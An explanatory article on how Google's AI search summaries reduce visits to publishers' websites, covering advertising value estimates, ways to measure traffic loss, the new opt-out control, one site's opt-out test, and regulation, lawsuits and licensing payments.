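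The last row is the product of the other four, so a single page view earns roughly one to three cents. By their estimate, English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month. At these rates, those visits would be worth $0.9 million to $3.1 million a month.

The calculation counts each lost visit as one lost page view, but some visitors open more than one page. About 40% of Wikipedia's traffic comes from links between its own articles. If search visitors follow those links as often as other visitors do, each visit produces about 1.7 page views, and 100,000 lost visits would cost $1,500 to $5,100.

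For fact lookups, using the average value of a visit probably overstates the loss. Many sites load adverts only as the reader scrolls, so someone who finds a date at the top of the page and leaves may see only one or two adverts out of five. If Google is right that the summaries mostly remove visits like these, each lost visit is worth less than average. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the lost visits didn't seem to be much shorter than the rest, so it is hard to justify valuing them much lower.

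The estimate also leaves out subscriptions and commissions, which can matter even if very few visitors pay. Suppose one search visitor in 5,000 eventually takes out a subscription worth $100. The 100,000 lost visits would then have brought in 20 subscribers and $2,000, about as much as the adverts would have earned. That rate is made up, and the real one is probably much lower for people checking an actor's age than for people reading an essay about the actor's films.

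### Do fact pages pay for in-depth work?

Advertising covers very little of the cost of in-depth articles, some of which can take months to investigate. In Pew Research Center's phone data from 2015, the average long article got 1,530 visits, which would earn $14 to $47 at the rates above. Ten times as many visits would still earn less than $500.

A fact page can be much more profitable. If a page with an actor's age and height takes an hour to write and gets 50,000 views a year for ten years, it earns $4,500 to $15,400. If publishers use that money to pay for reporting, AI summaries could harm in-depth work even if in-depth articles lose no readers.

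This is only an argument so far, because nobody seems to have published accounts showing how much reporting fact pages pay for, and they may not pay for any. A company that cared only about profit would keep the money from the actor's page and drop any investigation that loses money. The argument is stronger for publishers that want to do more reporting than reporting itself can fund, or where both kinds of page share costs such as editors, software and advertising sales staff.

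Losing visits to fact pages could push publishers towards in-depth work, since many already plan to shift from how-to guides to original reporting. They may spend a larger share of a smaller budget on reporting, so we don't know whether they would do more of it or less.

Fact pages might also help by introducing people to a publisher. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that fewer search visits mean fewer people who might later subscribe. There is some indirect evidence for this, since Chartbeat found that the longest articles had relatively more new and occasional visitors than shorter ones did. But we can't tell from this how many of those visitors first came to the site for a fact. A publisher could use its own records to follow first-time visitors to its fact pages for a few months and count how many return to read something longer.

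### Could the summaries run short of sources?

AI summaries depend on other people's pages. If the summaries take away the visits that reward writing those pages, people may write fewer of them and update them less often, which would leave later summaries with worse material. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this loop but don't estimate it.

They measured its first step, the loss of visits. For the second step, they cite studies of websites that rely on volunteers. After ChatGPT launched, people took part less and asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. On Wikipedia, popular new articles that resembled ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did, but the evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. Both studies are about chatbots, and volunteers may react differently from companies that depend on advertising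 revenue. Neither study shows that AI answers got worse as a result.

The loop should also affect some facts much more than others. Astronomers will calculate the dates of full moons whether or not anyone visits an astronomy site. An estimate of a celebrity's fortune or a test of ten vacuum cleaners exists only because someone paid for the work, so such facts are the most likely to disappear. Google would suffer too if they did, so it has a reason to pay for some of them.

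The main reply is that quick answers save people time, and a rough calculation suggests that this time could be worth more than the lost advertising. If each lost visit would have taken the searcher 20 seconds longer than reading the summary, 100,000 lost visits save about 556 hours. If people value their time at $6 an hour, that is worth about $3,300, slightly more than the advertising at the highest rate.

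The 20 seconds is a guess, and the calculation assumes that the summaries are correct. It also leaves out any later loss of sources, and the publishers that lose visits get none of the benefit. But it shows why Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan are right that a loss of visits doesn't by itself make people worse off.

Radsch argues that users gain nothing measurable, partly because people in the experiment stayed on websites just as long, and left just as quickly, with or without summaries. But that comparison covers only people who clicked, and any time saved would mostly go to people who didn't. The participants' ratings of Google are better evidence for Radsch's view, although they could easily fail to reflect a saving of a few seconds.

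### How a publisher can measure its own loss

Search Console's report on AI features initially counted only impressions, which a site owner could break down by page, country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Google added clicks on December 1.

Schwartz (2026) reported in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* that Google is also adding topics that group similar searches. It won't list individual searches, because many are unique and could reveal who made them. This makes Google's report much less useful for separating fact lookups from searches by people who want to read, since a topic such as "lawn weeds" could include both.

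On the same day, Google said that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week". Google had already reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews alone had 2.5 billion monthly users, so two billion clicks a week would be less than one click per user each week.

The report has other gaps. Wilson-Beales notes that Google's help pages don't explain whether the report counts clicks on Top Stories headlines inside an AI Overview. If it does, a news site could appear to get readers from AI answers when they clicked on a headline. On the two sites where he compared articles by age, recent articles had higher click-through rates than older ones in both AI features and ordinary search, so he suggests comparing each section of a site with its own usual rate.

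Google now adds a tag to the web address when someone in the UK clicks through from an AI feature, according to Southern (2026), *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*. British publishers can use the tag to see what those visitors do on their sites, including how long they stay. But if a visitor copies the address and sends it to friends, the friends' visits carry the tag too. To avoid counting them, the publisher has to check that each tagged visit came from Google.

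None of this measures lost visits. For that, a publisher can compare fact lookups with searches for in-depth reading over time:

1. **Fix the list of pages in advance.** Otherwise, the total will also change when the publisher adds new guides or deletes old ones.
2. **Sort by search as well as by page.** Search Console's ordinary report lists many of the searches that led to each page. A publisher can use them to separate "how old is" an actor from searches for the actor's life story, even if both lead to the same 4,000-word biography.
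3. **Compare the same months in different years.** This removes most seasonal changes. Search Console keeps only 16 months of data, so going back to early 2024 takes old exports or the site's own records.
4. **Check the rankings.** A page that fell from first place to eighth would have lost visits without any summary.

If a publisher's traffic from fact lookups fell by 40% and its traffic from searches for in-depth reading fell by 10%, it would have good evidence of a split between the two. It still couldn't be sure that AI Overviews were the cause, because people may also have taken their quick questions to a chatbot.

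The most common mistake is to compare searches that have a summary with searches that don't and attribute the whole difference to the summary. The searches usually differ in other ways too. Seer Interactive's data show how misleading this can be:

| Click-through rate | January 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with a summary | 3.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Searches without one | 2.8% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
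| Apparent effect of the summary | 14% higher | 59% lower | 37% lower |

Taken at face value, these figures would mean that summaries increased clicks in January and removed more than half of them by December. Some searches in the first row may not have had a summary yet in January, but the two groups would probably have differed even without AI Overviews. Following the same searches over time is safer, as long as the publisher also tracks similar searches that never got a summary, as Law did for Ahrefs.

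### Leaving the AI features

On August 31, 2026, Google began letting site owners worldwide remove their sites from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI summaries in Discover (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*). It had begun testing the control in the UK in June. A site that opts out gets no links or visits from these features, and Google doesn't use its pages to write the answers. Google says opting out won't affect the site's ranking in the rest of Search.

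Publishers could already keep a single page's text out of AI Overviews by adding a "nosnippet" instruction to its code. But that instruction also removes the line or two of text under the page's link in ordinary results, which probably reduces clicks there. Another older setting, Google-Extended, covers AI training and Google's separate Gemini apps but doesn't affect Search. The new control doesn't affect a site's ordinary listings, but for now it applies to the whole site, so a newspaper can't use it to withdraw its how-to guides and leave its news reports in.

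When a publisher opts out, its link disappears from the summary, but Google can still write the summary from other sites. Searchers still have little reason to click, and the publisher loses the visits its link used to bring. Opting out would help only if the summary became so much worse without the publisher's pages that more people clicked, or if Google stopped showing a summary.

That is hard to imagine for the date of the full moon, but more plausible for a review based on the publisher's own tests. Even then, other sites may repeat the results, as Brian Warner says they do with CelebrityNetWorth's estimates.

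Publishers would do better if they all opted out of the summaries together. If every astronomy site did so, Google might have nothing to summarise, and readers would go back to clicking on the ordinary results. But each site would do even better if it stayed in while the others opted out, because the summary would then link only to that site. Radsch argues for this reason that letting publishers opt out individually will do little to restore their traffic.

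Publishers have also had practical reasons to wait. Chris Dicker of Trusted Reviews said "everyone is holding off" because they didn't know how many clicks they would lose (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*). The December figures largely remove that reason. Dicker also expected the figures to arrive around Black Friday, when an experiment is riskiest for a site that earns commissions from shopping.

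The Professional Publishers Association also complained that a publisher has to leave all of the AI features or none of them. This especially worries publishers that get many visits from Discover. A news site that opts out might also lose its place among the Top Stories headlines inside AI Overviews, though Wilson-Beales notes that Google hasn't confirmed this.

New deals with Google may prevent some publishers from opting out of AI indexing, according to a July report by Tobitt (2026), *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*.

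The clicks a publisher gets from AI features are the most it could directly lose by leaving them. The actual loss should be smaller, since some of those readers would find the site in the ordinary search results.

### One site's 28 days without AI features

Cyrus Shepard, who writes about search marketing, tried the control on his own site. In *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (2026), he reports that the site disappeared from Google's AI answers within an hour. It had been getting 500 to 1,000 impressions a day in those answers, about 10% of its Google total. After 28 days he opted back in, and the impressions returned almost as quickly.

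Search Console didn't yet report clicks from AI features, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total Google clicks in periods with and without AI features. By his estimate, 0.9% of the AI impressions led to a click, compared with about 0.4% of the site's impressions overall. AI impressions were therefore a tenth of the total but supplied about 21% of the clicks. Ordinary links also seemed to get 2.3% more clicks when the site appeared in AI answers, perhaps because people trusted a site they saw twice.

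These percentages are based on very few visits. At a click-through rate of 0.9%, the AI features brought the site about five to nine visits a day, out of roughly 20 to 40. A fall of 21% over 28 days is too large to be random variation alone, but a change in rankings or public interest could have caused much of it.

The extra 2.3% is much less certain, because it amounts to only about 10 to 20 clicks over the whole period. We'd expect a total this small to vary by more than that from month to month by chance.

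The site is also unusual because Shepard had worked to get it cited in AI answers, and he warns that other sites' results could be very different. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews received about 7% of the clicks on searches that showed an Overview, or about 2% of all organic clicks. That is a tenth of Shepard's figure, but the experiment covered only desktop computers and left out AI Mode. Wilson-Beales found that AI features accounted for "a noticeable minority" of search clicks to the typical site he checked, so the usual share may be between the other two figures.

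Shepard measured what the site gains from having a link when Google shows a summary anyway. During the 28 days, the summaries still appeared, with links to other sites. So even if the 21% is exactly right, it doesn't show that AI summaries are good for the site's traffic. The site might have got more visits than in either period if Google had shown no summaries.

### Rules, lawsuits and payments

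Britain has the strongest rules so far. In June 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers opt out of its AI features and to credit their content more clearly (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*). Google also had to give British publishers click data by December 3, and must offer controls for individual pages by March 3, 2027. The rules don't require Google to pay for content, and clearer credit will bring visits only if more people click the links.

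The page-level controls could be more useful. A publisher could keep its fact pages out of AI Overviews and leave its in-depth articles in, or the reverse. It could also opt out a random half of its guides and compare visits to the two halves, which would be a much better test than Shepard's. But this too would measure only the value of a link in the summary, because Google would still show the summaries.

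The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content in AI answers without paying them properly or giving them a real chance to refuse. Radsch listed it among the cases still open on November 20, 2026, along with investigations in Brazil and India. The Commission could require payment or a better way to opt out, but so far the investigation hasn't changed how many visits publishers get or how much they are paid.

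American publishers have lost in court. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta declined to order an opt-out for publishers in the US government's case against Google, because no publisher had testified. On September 30, 2026, Mehta dismissed antitrust lawsuits by the education company Chegg and by Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*. The two companies had argued that Google uses its dominance in search to make publishers supply content for AI answers without payment.

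The publishers suing Google argued in part that they supply content in exchange for search traffic. Judge Mehta replied that they had only an expectation of traffic, and that "an expectation is not an agreement" (Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*). Under this ruling, Google doesn't owe publishers the visits they used to get.

The companies can appeal. Judge Mehta didn't decide whether the summaries infringe copyright, so a copyright case could still lead to payment (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*).

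Google has begun paying some publishers voluntarily. About 400 take part in its News AI licensing pilot, including *The Washington Post*, CNN and the *Financial Times*, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Google is also reportedly testing payments to publishers whose work contributes significantly to an answer in AI Overviews or AI Mode. The terms of that test aren't public.

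In the experiment, each search with a summary led to 0.25 fewer organic clicks, so websites lose about 250 visits for every 1,000 such searches. Based on the advertising benchmarks, those visits are worth $2.25 to $7.70 in advertising, which is roughly what Google would have to pay to make up for them.

Paying sites for what they contribute to a summary would also leave out some of the sites that lose money. When an AI Overview answers a question about weeds, every gardening site in the results below it can lose visits, but only the sites whose pages were used in the answer would be paid.
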